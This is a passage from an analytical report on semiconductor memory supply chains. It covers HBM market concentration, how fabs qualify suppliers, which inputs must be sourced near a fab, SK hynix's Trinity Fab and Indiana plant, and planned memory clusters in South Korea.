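| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (SK hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Final packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV scanners | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

HBM is twice as concentrated as design software and about half as concentrated as final packaging. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of leading AI models about 1,150. Akimitsu concludes that supply becomes more concentrated closer to the physical inputs, where competition authorities have the least power because the suppliers are abroad or under state control.

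The broad contrast between AI services and hardware holds up well, but the finer ordering of stages is less convincing. Final packaging comes after memory production yet scores almost twice as high, and copper mining, near the start of the chain, scores only 1,206. Akimitsu also measures chip markets by company and minerals by country, which makes tungsten production, at 6,242, look much more concentrated than HBM, at 4,174. Measured by plant location, HBM scores at least 6,462, slightly above tungsten.

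Measured concentration depends as much on which products the market includes as on the unit. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports Counterpoint's shares of the whole DRAM market for the third quarter of 2026, which give an index of about 2,800, well below HBM's. China's CXMT had 9 percent of that market but doesn't appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures, so its growth lowers the DRAM index without giving HBM buyers another source.

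Even the HBM market is too broad for some buyers. A company designing an accelerator around HBM4 needs to know who can supply HBM4. Shares of total HBM revenue don't show this, because most of that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 still came from the previous generation, HBM3E.

### What market shares leave out

A supplier is a substitute only if its product has passed the buyer's qualification tests. If an accelerator designer has approved two makers, which supply 60 and 40 percent of its HBM, the index for that designer is 5,200. If only one has passed, the index is 10,000, no matter how much the other two sell to other buyers. SK hynix had trouble getting HBM4 approved in 2026 while it still had the largest share of HBM revenue.

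An approved supplier can replace another only if it has memory to sell. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three makers as effectively sold out. If a maker with half the market stopped production, the other two would have to double their combined output to replace it. They could not do this quickly, since new tools alone can take more than a year to arrive. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and EUV scanners, which suggests that they cannot get enough memory elsewhere. A short stoppage might do less harm in a market with one supplier and large stocks than in a market with three suppliers and no spare stock or capacity.

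Buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of HBM consumption rose from about 45 percent at the start of 2024 to more than 75 percent at the end of 2025. That share alone puts the buyers' index above 5,600, higher than the sellers'. A smaller accelerator designer could run short even if all three makers were producing normally, because Nvidia had reserved most of the supply.

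Separate suppliers may also depend on the same source earlier in the supply chain, as two purifiers of hydrogen fluoride would if they bought from one chemical plant. The index can measure this if it is calculated from the sources' shares. Each source's share is found by multiplying every supplier's market share by the fraction of its material that it buys from that source, then adding the results. The index is the sum of the squares of these shares. Suppose three companies sell an etching gas and have 40, 30 and 30 percent of the market. Their index is 3,400. If the largest and one of the others buy all their raw material from plant X, while the third uses plant Y, the plants' shares are 70 and 30 percent and the index is 5,800. If the third company starts buying half its material from plant X, the index rises to 7,450, even though the three companies' market shares haven't changed.

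Silicon wafer makers compete with one another, but most of the very pure quartz for their crucibles comes from around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina.

Companies seldom have the data to calculate how concentrated their supply is, though the arithmetic is easy. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a global survey in which most companies understood their supply-chain risks only as far as their direct suppliers. Those suppliers may regard their own sources as trade secrets.

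Software can help analyze the information that companies publish. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract and score risks and opportunities from the public documents of five chip-industry companies. An independent check found 92.6 percent of the 76,207 items valid. The software's ranking of risks agreed only moderately with experts' rankings (the average correlation was 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Trade restrictions ranked as the main risk across the five companies. Better software might improve the rankings, but it would not find a shared source that none of the companies had disclosed or even knew about.

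### Why a cheap input can stop a fab

SK hynix states in its prospectus that no single supplier provides a substantial portion of its raw materials, but a shortage of even one cheap material could still stop production. In the same prospectus, it reports that raw material shortages have interrupted production from time to time, at its own fabs and at other chipmakers'.

A hypothetical fab spends equal amounts on 100 materials and buys each from a different supplier. Each supplier gets 1 percent of the spending, so the index for the fab's purchases is just 100, yet every material has only one source. If each source had a 1 percent chance per year of failing for longer than the fab's stock would last, and the failures were independent, the fab would have a 63 percent chance of at least one stoppage in a year (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

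If every material had a second approved source that could meet the fab's full needs, production would stop only if both sources of some material failed at the same time, and the chance of a stoppage would drop to about 1 percent. But if each material's two suppliers shared a plant further up the supply chain, and all the risk lay in that plant, the chance would be 63 percent again.

Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to explain why price is a poor guide to this danger. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input, and θ the input's share of that cost. Then:

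∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Wafers are about 10 percent of SK hynix's cost of sales, so a 50 percent rise in wafer prices would add about 5 percent to that cost. If a speciality chemical made up 0.1 percent of costs, a tenfold price rise would add only 0.9 percent, but losing the chemical altogether could still stop production. Akimitsu therefore argues that a cheap input threatens production mainly through loss of supply.

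HBM makes up about two-thirds of component costs for the companies that design accelerators. A 50 percent rise in its price would raise those costs by a third, so these companies have to worry about price as well as supply.

When a material is a small share of a fab's costs, the fab also has some protection in a shortage, which Akimitsu does not discuss. A memory maker can afford to pay ten times the normal price for a cheap material, and most other users can't, so it can outbid them for whatever remains. This works for an ordinary metal with many uses but not for a chemical that only chipmakers buy, since they can all afford the higher price. It also doesn't help if a government bans the sale.

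Supply disruptions appear to do more harm when an input is hard to replace. Akimitsu cites work by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly those buying specialised inputs.

### Scoring an input

A useful score should reflect how many sources a fab has, how long it would take to replace one, how much stock it holds, and whether its sources share an origin. The following method turns all four into an estimate of lost production:

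Lost output, in months = (f × T) − S

Here f is the largest fraction of the fab's supply that one event could remove, T is the number of months needed to replace it, and S is the stock in months of normal use. If the result is negative, the stock covers the whole interruption and the loss is zero. The calculation should be done twice, once for the failure of the largest direct supplier and once for that of the largest shared origin.

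The table applies the method to an imaginary DRAM fab and three of its inputs. Tungsten gas is tungsten hexafluoride, which fabs use to deposit thin layers of tungsten. The input for EUV scanners is the parts and service that keep the installed machines running.

| | EUV parts and service | Silicon wafers | Tungsten gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved direct sources | 1 | 3 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) |
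| Supply lost if the largest source fails | 100% | 40% (assumed) | 33% (assumed) |
| Supply lost if the largest shared origin fails | 100% | 70% (assumed) | 79% (see below) |
| Time to replace it | 24 months (assumed) | 9 months (assumed) | 6 months (assumed) |
| Stock | 3 months (assumed) | 2 months (assumed) | 2 months (assumed) |
| Output lost, largest source | 21 months | 1.6 months | 0 |
| Output lost, shared origin | 21 months | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |

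The wafer figures assume that two of the three suppliers have their plants in the same part of Japan. China produces 79 percent of the world's tungsten, and the tungsten figure assumes that the gas suppliers buy the same share of theirs from China. The 24 months for EUV is a guess at how long a fab would need to go back to older scanners. Before Micron adopted EUV, it made several generations of advanced DRAM on older scanners by printing the finest layers in several passes, so the change is possible but slow. If ASML kept servicing its machines and only stopped delivering new ones, the fab would keep its current output but could not expand as planned.

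Suppliers of tungsten gas share a dependence on Chinese tungsten, so a calculation that treats them as independent understates the risk. With three equal suppliers, two months' stock exactly covers the failure of one, but it would not cover the loss of Chinese tungsten, which would affect all three at once.

The table's order also differs from a ranking by HHI. Akimitsu gives no HHI for silicon wafers, only the top five firms' combined share of 90 percent, which implies an HHI of at least 1,620. Wafers could therefore score far below tungsten's 6,242, but they cause the larger loss in the table because they take longer to replace.

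This result depends heavily on the assumed times. If replacing Chinese tungsten took a year, the loss would be 7.5 months and tungsten would rank above wafers. New mines would not help in time, since construction alone takes four to five years even at a known deposit. But the rest of the world produced about 18,000 tonnes of tungsten in 2025, much of it for cutting tools and other industrial products, and chipmakers could probably outbid the manufacturers of those products. The limit might then be how quickly gas suppliers could get the metal refined and approved.

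The estimates show how much damage each interruption would do but not how likely it is, so planners still have to judge that. They also help planners compare remedies. Each extra month of wafer stock would save a month of output until the loss reached zero. A fourth wafer supplier would reduce the loss from an earthquake in Japan only if its plants were outside the country.

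## Working out which suppliers must be close to the fab

Buying from several countries protects a fab against a disaster in one of them, but only for inputs that can be shipped long distances. Silicon wafers can come from overseas, but piped nitrogen and engineers needed within the hour must come from nearby. Anyone planning a fab in a new place has to know which suppliers must set up there too.

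### What travels and what doesn't

Distance matters little when an input is worth far more than it costs to ship and the fab can stockpile it. A bare 12-inch wafer weighs about 130 grams, so a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month needs only about 13 tonnes of silicon a month. Finished wafers weigh about the same and are worth far more, so SK hynix can plan to make them in South Korea and stack the chips in Indiana. *Why SK hynix’s ‘Made in USA’ HBM starts in Korea* (Moon, 2026) quotes Lee Jong-hwan, an engineering professor at Sangmyung University, as saying that the wafer is easy to move but the manufacturing ecosystem is not.

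The table sorts the main inputs by how far away their source can reasonably be. Individual fabs differ, especially on bulk chemicals.

| Input | Workable distance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Another continent | Light, valuable and stable in a sealed box |
| Scanners, etchers and other machines | Another continent | One delivery lasts for years |
| Precursors and photoresists | Another continent | Small volumes and high prices, though some need chilling and expire within months |
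| Helium | Another continent | Travels as a liquid, but boils off if the journey takes too long |
| Bulk acids, peroxide and solvents | Preferably the same region | Heavy, cheap and hazardous |
| Cleaning of machine parts | Preferably a few hours by road | The same parts go back and forth all year |
| Service engineers | At the fab or a short drive away | A stopped machine loses output every hour |
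| Nitrogen | On site or within reach of a pipeline | Enormous volumes, used continuously |
| Ultrapure water | On site | Picks up impurities from pipes and tanks |

Freight costs explain most of the difference in how close chemical suppliers need to be. Suppose it costs 50 cents to carry a kilogram of hazardous liquid across an ocean. That would add 50 percent to the price of an acid that sells for $1 a kilogram, but only 0.05 percent to the price of a precursor that sells for $1,000. Some bulk chemicals are mostly water. The hydrogen peroxide used to clean wafers, for example, commonly arrives as a 30 percent solution. It also slowly breaks down and gives off oxygen, so it needs vented containers and doesn't keep indefinitely. A remote fab can still import these chemicals if it pays more and builds more storage.

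Nitrogen is hard to supply by road. A large fab can use around 50,000 cubic metres of the gas an hour. A road tanker holds about 20 tonnes of liquid nitrogen, which becomes 16,000 cubic metres of gas, so the fab would need about 75 tankers a day. Liquefying the gas would also use extra electricity. Fabs therefore pipe in their normal supply from a nearby plant and keep liquid nitrogen as a reserve.

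The company that treats a fab's water can be foreign, but its equipment and operators have to be on site. Kurita provides them through its Korean business. Kwon reports that this business uses a Korean research centre to adapt Kurita's methods for local customers, and that in August 2026 it opened a plant that makes treatment chemicals to each customer's requirements.

Parts cleaning could in principle happen overseas, but the fab would need more sets of parts. If a fab sends out 20 sets a day and a local cleaner returns them in five days, 100 sets are away at any time. With a 35-day round trip by sea, 700 would be away. At an assumed $20,000 a set, the fab would have $14 million tied up in absent parts instead of $2 million, which a memory maker could afford. A cleaning fault would be more serious, because hundreds more sets with the same fault might be on their way by the time the fab noticed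 it.

### How a fab approves an input

An input that can be shipped long distances without degrading still needs the fab's approval. This approval process, called qualification, is slow because a trace impurity may cause no visible problem until the chip is finished or has been in use for months. A typical qualification has five steps.

1. The supplier sends samples. The fab checks their composition, metals and particles, and compares several batches to see whether quality is steady. This usually takes weeks to a few months.
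2. The fab tries the material on test wafers, then on part of a production batch, with the usual material on the rest for comparison. Tyrwhitt Jones (2023), in *The Impact of a Potential PFAS Restriction on the Semiconductor Sector*, puts the time to make and test a leading chip at about 26 weeks. DRAM has fewer steps than the most complex processors and may take less, but each full trial still uses up months.
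3. The maker runs reliability tests on finished chips. Heat, humidity and voltage speed up ageing. A common test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and preparing the chips and analysing failures adds to that.
4. The customer approves the change if it could affect the product. For packaging materials, Tyrwhitt Jones reports that this work must start at least one to two years before the change, and more than six years before it for some uses.
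5. The fab locks the recipe. It fixes the approved material, the plant that makes it and the machine settings. This takes little time in itself, but the supplier can no longer change its own process freely.

The reliability tests depend on what could go wrong. For a new moulding compound, the engineering guide *Qualifying a New Process or Product* recommends exposing finished parts to soldering heat, repeated temperature changes, and humidity with the power on, and the compound passes only if the parts survive all three. Weebit Nano, a developer of memory technology, describes making several batches of wafers for qualification because a single batch might be unusually good. The first tests are for detecting early failures, and later ones cover the rest of the product's life.

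The number of chips tested matters as much as the number of hours. A common plan is to test 77 chips from each of three batches and allow no failures. If 1 percent of chips had the fault, the chance of all 231 passing would be 0.99²³¹, or about 10 percent. Passing the test therefore gives 90 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of chips have the fault. Reaching the same confidence for a fault rate of 0.1 percent would take about 2,300 chips.

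Estimates of the total time vary. Yoo Won-yang, who heads the Korean gas maker TEMC, says evaluating a material takes six months to two years, according to *3년 걸리던 소부장 상용화, 18개월로…SK하이닉스 트리니티팹의 목표* (권, 2026). Tyrwhitt Jones gives three to four years for adopting an existing substitute that needs no new equipment, and up to ten years or more if machines or buildings have to change. These longer figures come from work for an industry group that was preparing its response to possible limits on PFAS chemicals, and its members had a reason to stress the difficulty. They also cover replacing one chemical with another, which takes more work than approving a second source of the same chemical, so Yoo's range is the better guide for most changes of supplier.

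Moving a supplier's production to another plant can restart much of the qualification process. The new plant may use different raw materials, pipes, filters or containers, and any of these can add an impurity that the standard checks miss. Nair and Chin (2019), in *General Process Change Qualification framework for Wafer Fabrication*, state that any process change in a wafer fab requires qualification. The amount of testing depends on the change. For example, Qorvo, an American chipmaker that mainly makes radio chips, requires only a notice for some changes, according to its *Supplier Process Change Request Work Instructions*. A major change needs test data and Qorvo's approval before the supplier can use it in volume production.

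For inputs that are easy to ship, a new fab can start sooner by using material from a supplier's existing plant and qualifying a local plant later. If a government insisted on local materials from the first day, engineers investigating poor yields wouldn't know whether the fab or the material was the cause.

### What a small supplier gains from a nearby line

According to *SK하이닉스 첫 팹에 소부장 실증시설…'트리니티팹' 가보니* (권, 2026), memory makers ask new suppliers for proven data and a delivery record before they let a product onto a production line. A small company can hardly get either without access to a line. It can build its own test facility, but a single measuring instrument costs 1 billion to 5 billion won, roughly $0.7 million to $3.7 million. Otherwise, it has to wait until the memory maker has time to spare. During the 2026 shortage, each hour of testing used time when the line could have been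 making memory that customers wanted.

SK hynix is building a shared test line called Trinity Fab to shorten the wait. It will occupy about 3,300 square metres on the third floor of Y1, the company's first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, and will share that floor with a production cleanroom. SK hynix plans to open the test line's cleanroom in May 2027 and begin full testing in October. Y1 should ship its first production wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*.

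The project will cost 874.6 billion won, or $654 million. SK hynix provides about half by lending the cleanroom and staff for free, and the central and local governments pay the rest. The line will have 26 production machines, 11 measurement and inspection machines, and 14 supporting machines. Suppliers can test products on full-size wafers, and equipment makers can rent about a fifth of the floor for their own machines. Dina (2026) reports in *Trinity Fab* that an independent non-profit foundation will run the site so that suppliers don't have to expose their designs. Under a wider support plan, SK hynix will also pay up to half of a supplier's early development costs in advance, and will pay for the work even if it misses its targets.

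The foundation officially aims to cut the time to volume production by 30 percent. Its head, Lee Ki-jung, says a new machine normally takes three to four years to get from development to a customer's production line, and hopes to save as much as half of a three-year process. The equipment maker TES expects to save nearly a year. That is close to 30 percent of three years, but TES counts five to six years from first concept to volume production, so the saving would be less than a fifth.

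Much of this benefit comes from access, which a supplier could have without being nearby. A gas company can send a cylinder to Yongin from anywhere and get the results by email. An equipment maker gains more from being close, because its engineers have to adjust the machine, run more wafers and adjust it again. About 50 companies are due to move into the supplier park beside the fab, including ASML's Korean business and the Korean equipment makers Jusung Engineering and PSK.

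The test line's machines will arrive in stages until 2031. Its published list of processes covers wafer production but not stacking, so a company with a new bonding film for HBM would still need to test it elsewhere. Demand may also exceed the space. SK hynix surveyed about 500 suppliers, and 217 replied. Lee expects results from Trinity Fab to carry over to real production lines, but that will remain a forecast until a fab approves a product based on them.

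TEMC's experience shows that a supplier can succeed without such a facility. SK hynix chose the company for joint development in 2018, and by 2022 they had a Korean source of rare gases for chipmaking. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised prices sharply that year, and TEMC says its neon saved SK hynix about 30 billion won. The work had taken four years, so the gas would have arrived too late to help if the partners had started when the war began.

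### When the service engineers left

Machines can be shipped to a fab from far away, but the people who maintain them have to be within reach. In 2025, SK hynix temporarily lost the manufacturer's service for a machine essential to its HBM production.

Since 2017 Hanmi Semiconductor had been SK hynix's only supplier of thermal compression bonders, the machines that place each memory die on the stack. In March 2025 SK hynix ordered 12 bonders from a rival, Hanwha Semitech, for about $29.6 million, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers*. Hanmi was already suing Hanwha over patents. *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025) collects Korean press reports that Hanmi then raised its prices for SK hynix by 25 to 28 percent, began charging for maintenance that had been free, and withdrew its engineers from the HBM line at Icheon.

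Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) give the fullest English account in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They date the first big Hanwha order to the previous autumn and say SK hynix allegedly paid Hanwha more per machine, which would help to explain Hanmi's anger. By their estimate, SK hynix was "months if not weeks" from being unable to ship its main products. It had no quick replacement because Hanwha had not yet delivered its machines, and bonders from another supplier, ASMPT, didn't work for the twelve-layer HBM3E stacks that SK hynix was selling.

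SK hynix gave way and placed the order. *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order*, by Tsai and Wang, reports that Hanmi confirmed its engineers' return afterward. The order was tiny compared with the sales at risk. At the rate Bernstein estimated for the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix earns $30.7 million from HBM in about nine hours. Its HBM sales were smaller in early 2025, but even then a long stoppage would have cost far more than the order.

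Production never stopped, so nobody knows how long the bonders would have run without Hanmi. SK hynix's own technicians might have kept some running with parts from others. The estimate of weeks or months is plausible because the machines need frequent adjustment as well as repair. Hanmi had earlier formed a service team just for SK hynix, with 25 four-wheel-drive vehicles to reach it in bad weather, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Establishes Dedicated A/S Team for SK Hynix*. It also set up a team of more than 50 specialists to maintain and tune the HBM4 version of its bonder, according to the same newspaper's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Silver Phoenix' TC Bonder Team Dedicated to HBM4 Production*. A packaging plant on another continent would need its own resident team, because flying technicians in from Seoul to fix a broken bonder would take too long.

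But Hanmi is based in Incheon, less than two hours' drive from Icheon, and having its engineers so close did not protect SK hynix. A nearby supplier can fix a fault quickly only if it is willing to. SK hynix also needed a second working make of bonder, or a contract that kept maintenance separate from new orders. It appears to have drawn a similar lesson, as TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) cites a Korean report that the company had begun to review alternatives for all its Hanmi equipment. In a new location, a fab should ask each machine maker how many trained engineers will live there and which repairs the fab's own staff may do.

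### Why neither side wants to move first

Even when a supplier ought to be close, a single new fab may not buy enough to support it. A made-up example shows the problem. A plant that purifies hydrofluoric acid has fixed costs of $15 million a year and spends another $1 on each kilogram. Imported acid costs the fab $3 a kilogram, including freight. To match that price, the local plant has to sell:

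$15 million ÷ ($3 − $1) = 7.5 million kilograms a year, or 7,500 tonnes

Suppose each new fab uses 3,000 tonnes a year at full output.

| Fabs in the area | Acid needed per year | Local cost per kilogram | Supplier's yearly result at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 tonnes | $6.00 | Loss of $9 million |
| 2 | 6,000 tonnes | $3.50 | Loss of $3 million |
| 3 | 9,000 tonnes | $2.67 | Profit of $3 million |

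With only one fab, importing is cheaper than producing locally. A coordination problem arises if three fabs would come to a place with local suppliers, and suppliers would come to a place with three fabs, but each waits for the others. The acid plant's finances are worse in the first years than the table shows, because its fixed costs begin at once, while a new fab starts with few wafers and won't buy much acid until it has qualified the product.

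Someone can break the deadlock by covering the supplier's early losses. The first fab could promise to pay for a minimum quantity of acid whether or not it needs it, or a government could cover the $9 million a year until more fabs open. Either promise is risky because the second and third fabs may never be built. A supplier needs less help if it has other local customers, such as an ordinary chemical plant that could buy the less pure acid, although few industries would pay for the purest grade.

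South Korean officials face this problem in the planned south-western cluster. Kwon reports that they want suppliers to arrive while the fabs are still being planned, because recruiting them after construction would be too late. An industry source told Kwon that suppliers can't decide when or how much to invest until the plans for power and water are firmer. At Yongin, SK hynix is already building the first of four fabs, and suppliers have taken all 55 plots in the adjoining park. Those suppliers are also close to SK hynix's existing fabs at Icheon, so they don't have to rely entirely on the new ones. A first fab in a country without a memory industry can offer suppliers neither advantage.

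### Does know-how stay local?

Another common argument for building in an existing cluster is that companies learn from their neighbours. Engineers change jobs and suppliers carry ideas between customers, so yields rise faster. If so, a remote fab would fall behind even with perfect deliveries.

The classic test used DRAM. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. They assumed that a company's costs fall as its experience grows, and defined experience as:

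E = own past output + α × (past output of other companies from the same country) + γ × (past output of foreign companies)

α and γ would both be zero if companies learned only from their own work, and both would be one if companies learned as much from any company in the world as from themselves. A strong local effect would make α larger than γ.

On average, α was 0.28 and γ was 0.32. Costs fell by about 20 percent each time experience doubled. A company learned about a third as much from one more chip made by a rival as from one more of its own, and the rival's country made no clear difference. For six of the eight chip types tested, the data ruled out anything more than a small advantage for learning within a country. For the other two, the data were too imprecise to tell.

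At these values, the rivals' nationality has little effect on a company's costs. If a company has made 100 million chips, its domestic rivals 200 million and foreign companies 500 million, its experience is 100 + 0.28 × 200 + 0.32 × 500, or 316. If all the rivals were foreign, it would be 100 + 0.32 × 700, or 324, and the company's costs would differ by less than 1 percent. In both cases most of its experience comes from rivals, because together they have made seven times as many chips.

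Later studies of other chips found similar results. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, an older type of memory that keeps its data without power, and also found that companies learn mostly from their own production and about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used data from 2004 to 2019 and found strong learning across borders. However, their data exclude memory, and their model treats each country as having a single chipmaker, so it can't compare learning from domestic and foreign rivals.

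These results weaken the argument that a memory maker must have rivals nearby, but they don't settle where a fab can go. Irwin and Klenow had no cost figures, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. They also grouped companies by home country and had no data on individual plants. Texas Instruments counted as American even though it also made DRAM in Japan, close to Japanese rivals, so some of what looks like learning across borders may have happened between neighbours. Irwin and Klenow found that American companies learned as much from Japan as from one another, but without plant data they couldn't test whether two fabs in the same town learn more from each other than two fabs 1,000 kilometres apart.

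For a new site, it matters more whether a company's knowledge moves easily between its own plants. Irwin and Klenow couldn't test this, and the accounts they cite disagree. IBM's engineers reported that plants in Germany and Vermont quickly copied each other's improvements in memory yields, but a study of Japanese chipmakers argued that such knowledge transfers only partly because yields depend on conditions in each plant. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* supports the second view, finding that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed a process and is lost when the process moves. It also attributes learning to deliberate work on yields, whereas many earlier studies treated it as a by-product of volume. A maker can therefore recover some of the lost knowledge by sending experienced engineers to the new fab and keeping them there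 through the production ramp.

An established maker would bring most of its own experience to a new country, but a new company would depend on what others were willing to share. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that much of the learning across borders comes from licences, joint research, foreign investment and hiring, all of which companies can refuse and governments can block. None of the studies measured suppliers' service. Know-how from a rival in Japan might help a remote fab raise its yields, but the fab would still need a supply of nitrogen and someone to repair its bonders.

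## Judging a plan to make memory in a new place

Announcements of new memory plants usually give a location, a sum of money and an opening date, but these don't show how much of the work will happen there or whether the site can support it.

### Five questions to ask

The questions below are in this order because each answer affects what the next question needs to cover. For example, a plant that only stacks dies needs much less water and power than a fab.

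1. Which stage of production will move? It could be wafer production, stacking or final packaging, and it might not involve memory at all. Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, will make processors for other companies, so it adds nothing to the supply of HBM.
2. Which suppliers are already close enough? This matters most for nitrogen, ultrapure water and repairs. A local supplier helps only if the memory maker has approved its plant or can do so before the fab needs it.
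3. Who has committed the power and water, and by what date? A signed grid connection or a discharge permit is good evidence. A regional government's statement of what it could supply is much weaker.
4. Who will run the ramp, the period in which a new plant raises its output and yield to normal levels? This takes engineers who have already made the same product elsewhere, as well as local technicians.
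5. What will the plant still import? The remaining imports show which distant events could stop it.

Dates also need care because companies define a plant's start differently. It might be when the first wafer comes out, when a customer approves the product, or when the plant reaches volume production, and these can be many months apart.

The table shows the main projects as they stood in early December 2026.

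| Project | Product | Planned size | Planned start | Firmest step so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM stacks made from Korean wafers | One packaging plant | Second half of 2029 | Groundbreaking in August 2026 |
| SK hynix, Yongin, South Korea | DRAM wafers | Four fabs | Fourth quarter of 2027 for the first | First fab under construction |
| Samsung and SK hynix, south-west of South Korea | Memory wafers | Four fabs | June 2030 for the first two | Talks on where each fab will go |
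| Micron, Boise, Idaho | DRAM wafers | Two fabs | First wafers in mid-2027 and late 2028 | First fab under construction |
| Micron, Clay, New York | DRAM wafers | Up to four fabs | First wafers around 2030 | First concrete in July 2026 |
| Micron, Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM wafers | Expansion of an existing fab | Already producing | First EUV scanner in 2025 |
| SK hynix, Japan | Undecided | Undecided | None | Search for sites |
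| SK hynix and Intel, Ohio | Undecided | Undecided | None | Exploratory talks |
| Solidigm, Marcy, New York | NAND flash, a storage memory | Two fabs | None | Dropped in December 2026 |

### SK hynix in Indiana

SK hynix broke ground in late August 2026 on a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, that will cost just over $4 billion and be its first HBM site in the United States. At the ceremony, chief executive Kwak Noh-jung said the plant would deliver the first "Made in USA" HBM products. But Moon reports that the company will make the DRAM wafers in South Korea and ship them to Indiana for stacking, packaging and testing. Chen (2026), in the headline of *SK Hynix breaks ground on US$4 billion Indiana plant*, describes the plant as one that will package HBM, not make it.

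Both descriptions are partly right. DRAM dies become HBM only when they are stacked, so Indiana will do an essential part of the manufacturing. But the several hundred steps that turn bare silicon into those dies will stay in South Korea, along with most of the suppliers, the water demand and the capital.

The plant will need other imports as well. Lee reports that the Indiana plant will begin with HBM4E, an improved version of HBM4. If SK hynix keeps buying its base dies from TSMC, each American-made stack will combine a TSMC base die with memory dies from South Korea. The main makers of bonding machines and moulding compound are also in Asia. After stacking, the HBM still has to go to a final packaging line, which for most customers today means shipping it back across the Pacific.

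The Indiana plant would help if a fire closed SK hynix's stacking lines in Icheon or Cheongju, but not for long if the Korean power grid failed, because it would soon run out of wafers to stack.

The start date for SK hynix's Indiana plant has already slipped by a year. The company's July 2026 prospectus gave the second half of 2028, but by the groundbreaking, less than two months later, it was saying the second half of 2029. HBM4 was already in volume production in 2026, so by late 2029 the Korean plants will probably have been making HBM4E for some time. The ramp in Indiana should be easier because the engineers sent there will know the product well, but the newest stacks may still come from South Korea.

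SK hynix is spending far more in South Korea. In August 2026 it approved 54.3 trillion won ($38.3 billion) for two new fabs there through 2031. Of this, 35.2 trillion won is for a DRAM fab in Yongin and 19.1 trillion won is for a fab in Cheongju that will make NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives. The Yongin fab alone will get about six times as much as the Indiana project. The company is also building a large HBM packaging plant in Cheongju, called P&T7, so its stacking capacity is growing in South Korea too. The Indiana project therefore adds to Korean production without moving any existing stage out of the country.

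Moon quotes Kim Rok-ho, an analyst at Hana Securities, who sees little economic reason yet to duplicate South Korea's proven production base in America. His judgement concerns wafers, so SK hynix could still put more of its stacking near American customers, which would be much easier.

### Moving within South Korea

A plan for south-west South Korea would move wafer production, the harder stage, but keep it in the same country. Samsung and SK hynix each intend to build two memory fabs on a site of 8.26 million square metres around the military air base in Gwangju, roughly 240 kilometres from SK hynix's headquarters in Icheon.

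Each company's share of the investment is 400 trillion won, according to Kwon. The total of 800 trillion won is about $560 billion at the exchange rate in Moon's article. *South Korea's southwest chip hub plan faces supplier gap* (Wang, 2026) gives the total as $51 billion, which is too low by a factor of about eleven and looks like a conversion error.

Even the correct total is hard to interpret. It averages 200 trillion won per fab, nearly six times what SK hynix approved in August for the Yongin DRAM fab. The south-western fabs may be larger, and the total may include equipment that the companies would buy long after the fabs open, whereas the Yongin budget covers spending only to 2031. A budget that a company has formally approved is much better evidence of what it will build than a total for a whole region.

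#### Suppliers

The region has the country's weakest base of suppliers of chip materials, components and equipment, according to industry ministry data given to the lawmaker Koo Ja-keun and cited by Wang. The government's answer is that suppliers should arrive with the fabs, as officials told about 120 companies at a conference in September 2026.

Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips for others, is adding two advanced packaging buildings to its plant in Gwangju, at a cost of about 1 trillion won. It planned to start construction in October 2026 and open the first phase in November 2027. This shows that a packaging company can expand quickly where it already has staff and a site. But the expansion is weak evidence that suppliers will follow the memory fabs, because Amkor was in Gwangju before the plan and has many other customers.

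The lack of local suppliers may matter less in Gwangju than it would abroad. Trucks can reach the city from existing Korean chemical plants in a few hours, and Samsung and SK hynix have already approved many of those plants' products. The new fabs could therefore open with acids, gases and precursors from the same factories that supply the old ones, without the long tests that a new source requires. They could also send machine parts to the same cleaners. But they would need a nitrogen plant, a water treatment plant and resident engineers from each machine maker nearby from the first day. A count of suppliers by region does not separate these from companies that could serve Gwangju from their current sites.

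#### Power, water and land

The regional government has offered 6.3 gigawatts of power and more than 650,000 tonnes of water a day. Its representatives told the conference that these amounts matter less than whether the supply is there when a company needs it. That is a sensible standard, but the plan doesn't meet it yet. Chiang (2026) reports in *Power and water constraints cast doubt on South Korea's Honam memory cluster* that experts doubt the region can support fabs on this scale.

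The first two fabs would get half the power on offer, or 3.15 gigawatts. That is more than two large nuclear reactors produce, though the fabs may need far less. Water may be the harder problem, since Gwangju came close to rationing it during a drought in 2022 and 2023.

The schedule leaves little room for delay. 박 (2026), in *김정관 "호남 반도체 클러스터 팹 배치, 이달 안에 마무리 예정"*, sets out the government's targets as of November 2026:

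| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Companies decide where each fab will go | November 2026 |
| Government designates the industrial site | Possibly the second half of 2027 |
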